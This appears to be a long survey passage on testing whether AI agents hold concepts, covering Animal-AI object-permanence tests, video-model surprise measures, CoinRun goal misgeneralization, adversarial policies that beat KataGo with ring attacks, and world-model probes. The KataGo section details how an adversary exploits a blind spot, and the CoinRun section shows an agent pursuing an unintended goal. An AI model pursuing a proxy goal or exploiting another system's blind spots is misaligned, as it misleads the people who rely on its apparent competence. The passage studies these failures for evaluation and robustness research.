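Animal-AI is a program for running such variations. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a square arena, 40 units on each side, that represents an animal's enclosure. The agent is one unit across and sees the arena from its own position. It gains reward from green and yellow spheres, which represent food, and loses reward in red zones, which represent electric shocks. It also loses a little reward at every time step, which encourages it to act quickly. Researchers can add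 walls, ramps, tunnels and movable boxes, switch off the lights, or freeze the agent while something happens in front of it.

The environment comes with 900 tasks based on animal experiments, arranged in ten levels from finding food in an open arena to causal reasoning. The organisers of a 2019 competition kept these tasks secret while entrants trained their agents. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), an earlier description with the same title, reports that the best AI score during the competition was about 40%, while human performance was close to 100%. Object permanence was among the hardest categories for the AI agents. Children aged 6 to 10 also found it hard in later tests, as they did causal reasoning and comparing quantities. The two best entrants beat the children at simple food retrieval.

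A total score is a poor guide to which concepts an agent has. Voudouris and colleagues tested a hand-written agent that follows fixed rules to approach rewards and steer around obstacles. It would have come 27th out of 64 in the competition. Dreamer-v3, a learning system from 2023 that predicts how its surroundings will change, would have come 25th.

For object permanence alone, Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment*, introduced a much larger battery named O-PIAAGETS, after the psychologist Jean Piaget. It contains more than 13,000 tasks that require object permanence and about 250,000 simpler ones that test whether an agent can move, climb and avoid danger. Three kinds of task have done most of the work in later studies:

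- In the cup task, a reward drops behind one of three walls. The agent must climb the right ramp to reach it and can't come back from a wrong one.
- In the grid task, the reward falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor.
- In the chick task, based on an experiment with newly hatched chicks, the reward rolls away and in some versions the lights go out before it turns left or right. When they come back on, it is out of sight, and only one side has a wall large enough to hide it.

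Each test has a control version with the same layout, but the reward stays visible because the walls are transparent or missing or the holes are shallow.

The tasks are deliberately combined so that a simple rule that solves some of them fails on others. An agent could solve every cup and grid task by going to where it last saw the reward, but that rule fails in the chick tasks with a blackout, because the reward moves in the dark. An agent could solve many chick tasks by going behind the largest wall, but that rule is useless when there are three equal walls, or holes and no walls.

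### Trained agents and children

Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave these tasks to 30 children aged 4 to 7, to agents that moved at random, and to a rule-following agent with no memory. They also trained ten agents, five with Dreamer-v3 and five with PPO, a common method that adjusts the policy directly without predicting the surroundings. The table shows the percentage of tasks that four kinds of participant passed. The table's Dreamer agent was trained on all the simple and control tasks but none with hidden rewards.

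| | Cups, visible | Cups, hidden | Grid, visible | Grid, hidden | Chick, visible | Chick, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 47 | 61 | 71 | 69 | 71 | 68 |
| Rule-following agent | 42 | 11 | 58 | 4 | 68 | 49 |
| A Dreamer agent | 1 | 0 | 70 | 6 | 41 | 21 |
| Random agents | 13 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

Control tasks in which the reward stays visible help explain why an agent fails when the reward is hidden. The Dreamer agent never passed a hidden cup task, but it hardly ever passed the visible version either, so its failure is not evidence that it lacks object permanence. In the grid task, it did as well as the children when the reward was visible and failed almost completely when it wasn't, so poor navigation can't explain that failure.

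Lack of practice could explain the result, since the agent had trained on the visible grids but had never met a deep hole. Another Dreamer agent had trained on 300 hidden tasks of various kinds and still passed only 6% of the hidden grids, although it also passed only 21% of the visible ones. The rule-following agent, which has no memory, passed about half the hidden chick tasks just by going around walls, so a learning agent passing a quarter of them is very little evidence of object permanence. Voudouris and colleagues concluded that only the children showed robust object permanence, at least given how the agents were trained. These were small agents built with methods from 2017 and 2023, so the result shouldn't be generalised to newer or larger systems.

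### Triangulation

Comparing a hidden task with its control is a simple case of triangulation, which means combining results from tasks that make different demands. Suppose an agent fails to reach a reward behind a wall. It may lack object permanence, or it may navigate badly. If the two explanations start out equally likely and each gives the agent a 20% chance of success, they remain equally likely after the failure.

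The agent then reaches a distant reward in plain view. An agent that moves well but lacks permanence would do this 90% of the time, and a bad navigator 20% of the time. The probability that it lacks permanence becomes

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.82$$

The success with the visible reward makes the earlier failure informative. A second such success would raise the figure to about 95% if the two results are independent.

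This holds only when there are just two possible explanations. A third could be that the agent has a poor memory, which would let it reach 20% of hidden rewards and 90% of visible ones, the same rates as an agent that lacks object permanence. If all three explanations start out equally likely, the same two results leave lack of object permanence at 45%, poor memory at 45% and bad navigation at 10%. More tests with visible rewards would not distinguish the first two. Hiding the reward for only a moment might, because an agent with a short memory should then succeed and one without object permanence should still fail.

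### Measurement layouts

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated way to infer an agent's abilities from its successes and failures, which can't be done by hand when there are hundreds of tasks and half a dozen abilities. The method uses a "measurement layout", a diagram of how a task's demands and an agent's abilities combine to produce success or failure. The first study used 68 agents from the Animal-AI competition and 69 of the competition's simpler tasks. The researchers knew nothing about how the agents were designed.

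The researchers begin by describing each task in numbers. Here they used the distance $d$ to the reward, how small the reward was ($s$, higher for smaller rewards), whether it started behind the agent ($b$, from 0 for in front to 1 for behind), and whether it lay to the left or right ($x$, −1 or 1, with 0 for the centre).

Each agent has an unknown navigation ability $N$, visual ability $V$, bias $r$ towards one side, and noise level, any of which may differ between agents. Each ability is measured in the same units as the corresponding task demand, so an agent with $N = 3$ can navigate to a reward 3 units in front of it about half the time.

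Linking functions connect the two lists. The basic one takes ability minus demand and turns the difference into a probability with the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 as ability outstrips demand:

$$p_{\text{nav}} = \sigma\big(N - d(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}b) + r x\big), \qquad p_{\text{vis}} = \sigma(V - s)$$

The layout multiplies the two probabilities because an agent that can't see the reward gains nothing from moving well. If one ability could make up for another, the researchers would add them instead. A final step mixes in a constant, weighted by the noise level, to allow for failures that the layout doesn't explain.

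Bayesian inference runs this backwards. It starts with broad prior distributions over the possible profiles and weights each profile $\theta$ by how probable it makes the agent's actual results, where $y_i$ is 1 for a pass on task $i$ and 0 for a failure:

$$P(\theta \mid y) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{69} p_i(\theta)^{y_i}\big(1-p_i(\theta)\big)^{1-y_i}$$

A sampling program draws a few thousand profiles in proportion to this weight. Their average is the estimate for each ability, and their spread shows its uncertainty. Unlike the usual methods for scoring human tests, this method doesn't need a population of other test-takers, so adding a new agent doesn't change the estimates for the others.

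One competitor, Juohmaru, passed 54% of the tasks. Its estimated navigation ability was 2.50 and its estimated visual ability was 0.92. Leaving noise aside, these values give it a 58% chance of reaching the largest kind of reward when it is 1 unit in front and a 2% chance when it is 4 units behind. Two other entrants, cocel and ocorcoll-AI, had almost the same total score (36% and 39%) but nearly opposite profiles. Cocel's estimated abilities were 0.25 for navigation and 1.07 for vision, while ocorcoll-AI's were 1.65 and 0.31.

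The uncertainties are large, though. Burden and colleagues explain the poor score of an agent called Thursday by its strong pull to the right, estimated at 1.14, but the standard deviation of that estimate was 0.76, not much narrower than the 1.0 they had assumed before seeing results. To test the profiles, they held back a fifth of the tasks and predicted the results from the rest. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of tasks, the profiles gave better predictions than the agent's average score, but they did not help with the best agents. One possible reason is that visual ability can't exceed 1.9, so the formula gives a predicted success rate of at most 87% even for the largest reward, while the top entrants passed 99% of the tasks.

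### Thirty agents with known abilities

The competition agents' true abilities are unknown, so the first study can't show whether the profiles were right. For the second study, Burden and colleagues split into two teams. Team A invented 30 agents, each only a list of pass rates, and generated their results on 2,188 tasks from O-PIAAGETS. One agent, for example, passed 95% of tasks without lava in the arena and 10% of tasks with it. Team B had to infer the agents' abilities without knowing how Team A had made the agents. Its layout had seven abilities, including memory and object permanence. The demand on object permanence rose with the number of hiding places and the time the reward was out of sight.

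Team B described the agents correctly in about 75% of cases. It did best with agents that had object permanence and one specific weakness, such as lava or ramps. A total score would not have distinguished that weakness from a general lack of ability. The typical error in estimating permanence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.13 for the 13 agents that Team A had built only from features in the layout, compared with 0.28 for all 30 agents.

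The other mistakes came mostly from things the layout left out. One agent usually failed when a wall was bright green, but Team B had not included colour and reported a slight weakness with lava instead. Agent 23 could track hidden objects only in cup tasks. Team B judged it to have low object permanence and trouble with platforms, which the cup tasks happen not to contain. This profile was wrong, but it scored 0.012 for prediction error on tasks held back from the analysis, where 0 is perfect and always guessing 50% scores 0.25. A wrong diagnosis can therefore predict almost perfectly if the new tasks have the same accidental patterns as the old ones.

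The method failed completely with two agents that Team A called fraudsters. They had no object permanence and went to where they had last seen the reward. Team B judged that both had object permanence, and estimated it to be as high as that of an agent that passed every task. One of the fraudsters passed 99% of the whole battery. The chick tasks could have exposed them, but only 36 of the 2,188 tasks were hidden chick tasks, and the fraudsters' strategy failed in only some of those.

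Burden and colleagues suggest giving such tasks more weight when an agent does well on everything else. It might be better for the layout to include the rival hypothesis that the agent is a fraudster following a rule. One fraudster passed 25% of the tasks where its rule didn't apply. If a genuine tracker would pass 95% of them, each failure is 15 times as likely from the fraudster (75% against 5%), and two failures multiply the odds in favour of the fraudster by 225. Those few tasks were informative, but the layout treated the failures as noise because it didn't include that hypothesis.

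There is also some doubt about what the fraudsters lacked. Burden and colleagues define object permanence behaviourally, as acting as though objects continue to exist when one can't perceive them. An agent that walks to the place where a ball disappeared does act that way most of the time, but it can't work out where an object went while nobody was watching. One could call that a missing concept or a concept with a narrow range, and the pass rates fit both descriptions.

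### Surprise at impossible events

Babies can't navigate an arena, so psychologists measure how long they look at events. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back towards a box. Sometimes the screen stopped at the hidden box, and sometimes it seemed to pass through it. The babies looked longer at the impossible event, as if it had surprised them. Critics pointed out that the babies may have preferred the full swing because it was familiar, since they had already watched it many times without a box.

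For a video model, the usual stand-in for looking time is prediction error. The model sees part of a clip, usually 16 to 32 frames at a time, and predicts the rest. *Surprise* is the distance between the prediction $\hat z$ and what the clip actually contains, $z$:

$$S = \lVert \hat z - z \rVert$$

Some models fill in the missing part of a video clip by predicting every pixel. Meta's V-JEPA predicts the activations that the missing part would produce, so it doesn't need to predict the position of each leaf on a tree. The tester shows the model two clips that differ only in one impossible event, and measures its surprise, or prediction error, on each. The model is correct if its surprise is higher for the impossible clip, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

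*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reported that V-JEPA did well on most of the physical principles tested. The study used untrained networks as a control, to check that the ability came from learning and not from the network's design. V-JEPA tended to make errors in the same conditions as people.

IntPhys, the test set behind the best of these results, had simple scenes, so Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) made 1,416 new videos for *IntPhys 2*, with realistic lighting, moving cameras and longer periods in which objects are out of sight. Each scene comes as a set of four clips. For example, a ball rolls down a path and either goes straight on or bounces off, with or without a brick in the way. Going straight on is possible only without the brick, and bouncing only with it, so a model can't succeed by always rating one kind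 of movement as implausible. The videos test permanence, and also whether models expect objects to keep their shape, move continuously and block one another. For comparison, three people judged whether each video was plausible, and the majority judgement counted.

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
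| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | no figure given | 96.4% | 92.4% |

Gemini, a language model that accepts video, answered a question about each clip, while the other three systems received surprise scores. The main-set figures overstate how well all four performed, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. On the 506 pairs in that set, the best of a dozen independent rounds of random guessing would average about 53.6%, so V-JEPA's 53.8% is hard to distinguish from guessing. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may do better.

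The fall from 98% to 54% could mean that V-JEPA never had much grasp of object permanence and had learned some regularity found only in simple scenes. It could also mean that something else in the new test hindered the model, as the container hindered the dogs. Moving cameras don't seem to be the cause, because the models did no better overall with fixed ones. Realism doesn't seem to be the cause either, since V-JEPA scored only 52% on the subset with plain backgrounds and coloured shapes, although results on small subsets are noisy. Limited memory is a more likely cause, because a model that processes 16 frames at a time can't detect that a ball is missing if the ball was last visible before those frames. Bordes and colleagues adapted the procedure for longer clips but acknowledge that the model still has to remember the hidden object.

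There are also objections to the measure itself. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) notes that it assumes a model whose predictions capture real physics will predict possible videos more accurately than impossible ones. But prediction error has many other sources. Bordes and colleagues include repeated versions of some scenes that differ only in details such as drifting clouds, to show how much such changes affect the score. *LikePhys* (2025) points out that the method doesn't suit many video generators, which work from a text description and can't predict the rest of a clip from its opening frames. It proposes testing instead whether such a model assigns a higher likelihood to a physically valid video than to an invalid one.

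High surprise at a vanishing ball would show only that a model distinguishes that clip from one in which the ball doesn't vanish. An agent in the Animal-AI arena has to use the distinction to decide where to go. The informative next test for V-JEPA would keep the IntPhys 2 scenes but hide the object for less time. If the scores recovered, that would show that memory was the problem.

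## Tests with unfamiliar cases and new learning

CoinRun is a platform game for testing whether agents can handle levels they have never seen. The agent starts at the far left, has to get past lava and monsters, and receives a reward only for collecting a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, describes a program that generates as many levels as researchers want, always with the coin at the far right. An agent that completes thousands of new levels can deal with new arrangements of obstacles. But it may not be responding to the coin at all, because running to the far right would always reach it.

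In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent usually ran past the coin to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles.

### What the moved coin rules out

If the designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the end of the level instead of for getting the coin, it would have received the same rewards at the same moments on the training levels, and training would have adjusted the network in the same way. The rewards therefore could not favour "get the coin" over "go right". The agent learned whichever rule was easier for the network to pick up, which was probably "go right".

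The agent could plainly still play the game, which makes its failure informative, much as success with visible rewards did in the Animal-AI tests.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on 50,000 levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a program that only moves right and jumps at random got it in 55.50%, so the agent's success rate alone would have been misleading. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. They also watched the agent play, and in one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. The paper mainly presents a company's own training method, but these figures are for an ordinary agent.

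So the agent doesn't go after coins, although most people who watched the training levels would have assumed it did. "Move right" fits its behaviour, but so does "go to the wall", since every level ends in a tall wall. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and ran through every time.

The agent's critic is an extra output that estimates how much reward is still to come and helps to train the policy. Its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the agent could pass through the wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached it. The critic had learned to value a place, although the policy had learned to move in a direction, so a researcher who looked only at the critic would have attributed the wrong destination to the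 agent.

In some tests, no choice is wrong. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Training had not established whether colour or shape mattered, so the result shows how the agent sorted objects, but not that it made a mistake.

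The remedy is to include cases in training that distinguish between the possible concepts. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents go for it far more reliably. If a policy that ignores the coin still hits it in about half of those levels, it loses only about 1% of its total reward, but that was evidently enough to change what the network learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. This is better evidence that the agent learned a concept, because most of those positions were new to it.

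### A ring of stones

The CoinRun levels had an obvious flaw. One might expect fewer gaps in programs that play the board game Go better than any human, since they learn by playing a huge number of games against themselves.

*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) gives the rule for when a group of stones in Go is alive. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a board. The empty intersections next to a group of connected stones are its *liberties*, and the opponent captures the group by occupying all of them. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it even with the best play. This usually means that the group encloses two separate empty points, which the opponent can't fill at the same time. Judging which groups are alive is a basic skill in Go.

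In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues began training an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could look up how that copy's network would respond to any position. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early. The researchers blocked that trick and trained a new adversary with about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

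The new adversary builds a small group that KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could save the ring at many points but doesn't. For most of the game, it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it loses the ring.

| Look-ahead steps KataGo used per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
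|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 steps of look-ahead, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More look-ahead helps because it applies the real rules of capture to possible future positions, but ten million steps take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

Human amateurs beat the adversary, so it does not win by playing Go well. If it were a stronger player overall, its victories would not be evidence of a particular blind spot.

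A person can use the same method. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes how Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then beat KataGo without computer help while playing. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving it a head start of nine stones, an advantage with which a professional would beat practically anyone. Most people could not repeat this, because Pelrine is a strong amateur, about the equivalent of an international master in chess according to the 2023 essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*.

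Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against a third program, ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, so it should not win any games against such programs unless they share KataGo's weakness.

### Counting around a loop

KataGo's developer, David Wu, proposed an explanation in the discussion below *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. He edited positions that KataGo misjudged, breaking the ring but keeping the group inside it surrounded, and the error disappeared. KataGo therefore very likely has trouble with the ring itself, rather than with surrounded groups in general.

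KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer combines the information at each point of the board with information from its immediate neighbours. Such a network could count liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. If stone $i$ adds $\ell_i$ liberties to the total it receives, it passes on

$$m_i = m_{i-1} + \ell_i$$

Along a line of stones, the total number of liberties starts at zero and is correct at the other end. A ring has no end, so the count can go round again and include the same liberties more than once. In a ring of 20 stones with 4 liberties, the total would be 4 after one lap, 8 after two, and 12 after three. A network that counted this way would treat a ring in serious danger as safe.

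Wu was more than 70% confident that something like this was happening. He estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training would rarely have corrected the mistake.

### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new network that used only 32 look-ahead steps. But after the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 steps.

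Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs. One alternated nine rounds of training the adversary with nine rounds of training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, which lets distant points on the board exchange information directly. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won with ring attacks when the repaired program used 65,536 look-ahead steps. The figure for December 2023 comes from the institute's summary, *Beyond the Board* (2024).

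| Repair | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, network of December 2023 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, network of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer | 78% |

Because the transformer failed, convolution can't be the whole cause, although the rarity of rings in self-play could still be. The repairs did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round experiment when the program used 512 look-ahead steps, but only 4% when the program used 4,096.

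### A missing concept or a gap

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* gives two possible explanations for these failures. KataGo may nearly have the concepts of living and dead groups, with one or two bugs that more training would remove. Or it may have learned something that resembles those concepts but fails in so many situations that people can always find a new one. Tseng and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and write that Go programs "fail to represent" ring shapes, which amateurs easily learn.

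That wording is too strong in one respect, because KataGo's network does respond to the ring, though in the wrong way. Breaking a ring changes KataGo's evaluation, so something in the network must differ between rings and broken rings. Wang and colleagues found such a difference when they compared two positions that differed by a single stone, only one of which had a closed ring. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few groups of units in layer 26 differed strongly.

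The readings lead to different predictions about repair. If KataGo has a general concept of a living group but goes wrong on rings, training on some rings should fix its play on most others. If it has a collection of rules for familiar shapes, it will need separate training for each new kind of ring. The results so far fit the second prediction better. The adversaries beat repaired networks by using larger rings or smaller groups inside the rings, changes that hardly affect how difficult the position is for a person.

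In KataGo's defense, Wu pointed out in the discussion below *Beyond the Board* that rings vary tactically in a vast number of ways, including their size, their liberties and the state of the group inside. Ordinary races to capture are just as varied, and some are too hard even for professionals who have studied them all their lives. Wu still thinks that too little carries over from ordinary races to rings, and that KataGo fails even on some rings that people find simple. An adversary also looks for the worst cases, so its win rate can't measure how often KataGo misjudges rings in general. To measure that, researchers would need to leave whole kinds of ring out of the repair training and then test the network on a random sample of those rings.

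KataGo meets the working definition of a concept for ordinary groups, because it judges new ones extremely well and uses those judgements in play. The claim should exclude large rings, except the kinds on which a repair has been shown to work. Another of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries exposed a different gap, winning 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 steps by exploiting a rule against repeating positions.

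Wu's broken rings served as controls for the closed ones. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) applies the same idea on a larger scale to a language-based Go agent. A move gives *atari* if it leaves an enemy group with exactly one liberty. In each of 1,000 pairs of positions, the same move gave atari in one position but not in the other. The model judged both correctly in only 14.6% of pairs and answered "atari" to both in 58.1%. It called the move atari in 72.7% of the positions where this was true and 59.6% of those where it was false, so the number of liberties made little difference to its answers. For another move, which never gave atari, it was right about both positions in 91.8% of pairs. A test of only such moves would have greatly overstated the model's ability.

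### Learning a new task from a few examples

Someone with a concept can use it to learn new things. A person who can work out where a bus is on its route, and then learns that the fare goes up at the third stop, can apply that rule however the bus got there. Vafa, Chang and colleagues turned this idea into a test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). A learner that sees only a few examples has to guess the rest, and its *inductive bias* is the kind of guess it tends to make. Their inductive bias probe checks whether a trained model makes the guesses it would make if it were using a particular world model. Despite its name, the probe tests behaviour and does not read the network's activations.

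In the simplest test, an agent moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The model has already learned to continue lists of moves.

1. Choose a world model, which assigns a state to every input. Here the input is a list of moves and the state is the final position. "Right" and "right, right, left" both lead to position 2.
2. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and make a small dataset of lists of moves with the labels of their final positions.
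3. Train a copy of the model further on this dataset, then record the labels it gives to other lists.
4. Repeat this with many different random labellings.
5. Check whether lists that end at the same position get the same label, and whether lists that end at different positions tend to get different ones.

The test doesn't count correct answers, because the examples may leave some positions unlabelled and the world model allows either label for those. It uses two scores. If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the model's answer to input $x$ after training on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ is the state, they are

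$$\text{respecting state} = P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{distinguishing state} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

Both scores are necessary because a model that gave every input the same label would respect state perfectly but never distinguish one state from another. Vafa and colleagues report them on a scale from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one.

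They ran the test on five network designs, for both the line and Othello. In Othello, the state is the board position that a list of moves produces. The Othello models had trained on 20 million games. The table gives the results for three designs and for a transformer with no training before the test. LSTM and Mamba-2 carry a running summary along the sequence.

| | Line: respects state | Line: distinguishes state | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes state |
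|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

In the line task, every trained model's preferred next move was always legal, but the transformer's answers on new tasks only loosely followed the position. In Othello, the preferred moves were legal roughly 90% of the time or more. However, training on 20 million games did not make the transformer's answers on new tasks follow the board any more closely, and it made the transformer worse at distinguishing boards.

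Vafa and colleagues found a partial explanation. The models tended to treat different Othello boards as alike when the boards allowed exactly the same next moves. When the researchers trained a model to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong but still produced one with the correct set of legal moves. The original training had rewarded predicting the next move, which depends more on which moves are legal than on the exact board. Similarly, CoinRun had rewarded any behavior that led to the right-hand end.

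### Orbits without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler used geometrical patterns such as ellipses to predict where planets would be. Newton's laws explained those patterns and also applied to problems other than orbits. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that could predict orbits had learned anything like Newton's laws.

Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions for systems it had not seen were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error). They then gave it 100 small new tasks in which the answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

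Next they trained it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The network saw 1% of the true forces in our own solar system and predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different laws, all of them nonsense. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five did not include distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law.

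The comparison is not quite fair, because the comparison model was given the planets' masses, while the network had only their positions. A planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so its positions reveal little about that mass, but the force on it is proportional to its mass. This could explain many errors in the size of the forces. It explains less well why some laws leave out distance, which the network could work out from the positions.

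### Representations that don't guide new learning

A network could score low on the inductive bias probe even if it represents the state and uses it for its original task, because further training on a small dataset may not draw on that representation. A superficial pattern may reduce errors on the new examples sooner than the state would. This objection has some force for Othello, because other researchers have found board information in similar networks and changed the networks' moves by altering it. Concluding from low scores that a network does not represent the board could therefore be under-attribution.

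Vafa and colleagues reply that the network may not use the information found in its activations, and that the result can depend on how the researcher describes the board. Their test measures how a model learns, which matters because people adapt these models to new tasks. Models that scored higher on it also did better at learning to answer three new questions about the Othello board, such as whether black or white had more tiles.

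This is a good defence of the test, but it only partly answers the objection, because altering the activations can show that the network uses the information in them, while reading them can't. Researchers could test whether the extra training caused the low scores by freezing the network and training only a new output layer on activations known to encode the board state. If the new layer's answers followed the board state, the information was available and ordinary retraining had failed to use it. Until someone does this, the low scores are evidence against these networks having a concept of the board that serves several purposes, but not against their having a representation that they use to choose legal moves.

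## What an agent's choices prove about its model of the world

Vafa and colleagues asked whether networks trained on one task had learned a model of the world that could serve other tasks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) started instead with an agent that already succeeds at many tasks and asked what it must know to do so. In *General agents contain world models*, they proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment behaves, at least in the sense that this information can be recovered from its choices. Their proof includes a procedure for recovering it without looking inside the agent. The result contrasts with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that an intelligent agent needs no internal model because the world is its own best model and the agent can keep looking at it.

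### The theorem

A world model here is a set of estimates $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$, one for each probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that the environment moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states, that these probabilities don't change, and that the agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the state exactly and never chooses at random.

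The goals consist of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state or taking a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can combine sub-goals in sequence and offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

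The agent need not be perfect. It has a failure rate $\delta$, which means that its chance of reaching any goal up to depth $n$ is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If the best possible robot would succeed 60% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.5, this one must succeed at least 30% of the time. Under these assumptions, for $n$ greater than 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate of each probability. If the true probability is $p$, the estimate is wrong by at most

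$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}\cdot\frac{p\,(1-p)}{1-\delta}}$$

For a probability of 0.7, the formula gives these maximum errors:

| Failure rate | Depth 21 | Depth 201 | Depth 2,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.145 | 0.046 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.205 | 0.065 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.458 | 0.145 | 0.046 |

Making the goals four times as deep roughly halves the error. An agent that achieves at least a tenth of the best possible success rate on very long goals must know its environment well, even if it usually fails. Rare events are an exception. If an event happens one time in a hundred, the maximum error for a perfect agent at depth 201 is also about one in a hundred, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

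### Ten tries at a door

Suppose a robot faces a door and two buttons. Each time the robot pushes the door, it has a 70% chance of opening, and then it swings shut. The researcher gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press the left button and then have the door open at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or press the right button and then have the door open more than $k$ times. After pressing a button, the robot can only keep pushing the door and can't influence how many times it opens, so the number of openings follows a binomial distribution.

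| $k$ | Opens at most $k$ times | Opens more than $k$ times | A perfect agent presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | right |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | right |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | left |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | left |

The researcher raises $k$ from 1 and records only which button the robot presses first. The algorithm that Richens and colleagues give stops at the first $k$ for which the robot presses left, here $k^*=7$, and returns

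$$\hat P = \frac{k^*-\tfrac12}{10} = 0.65$$

This estimate is 0.05 too low, well within the maximum error of 0.145 for goals of depth 21 (one button press, ten pushes and ten outcomes). A perfect agent would switch at the same point for any door that opens between about 65% and 74% of the time, so ten tries can't give a much more precise estimate. To recover the whole model, the researcher repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome.

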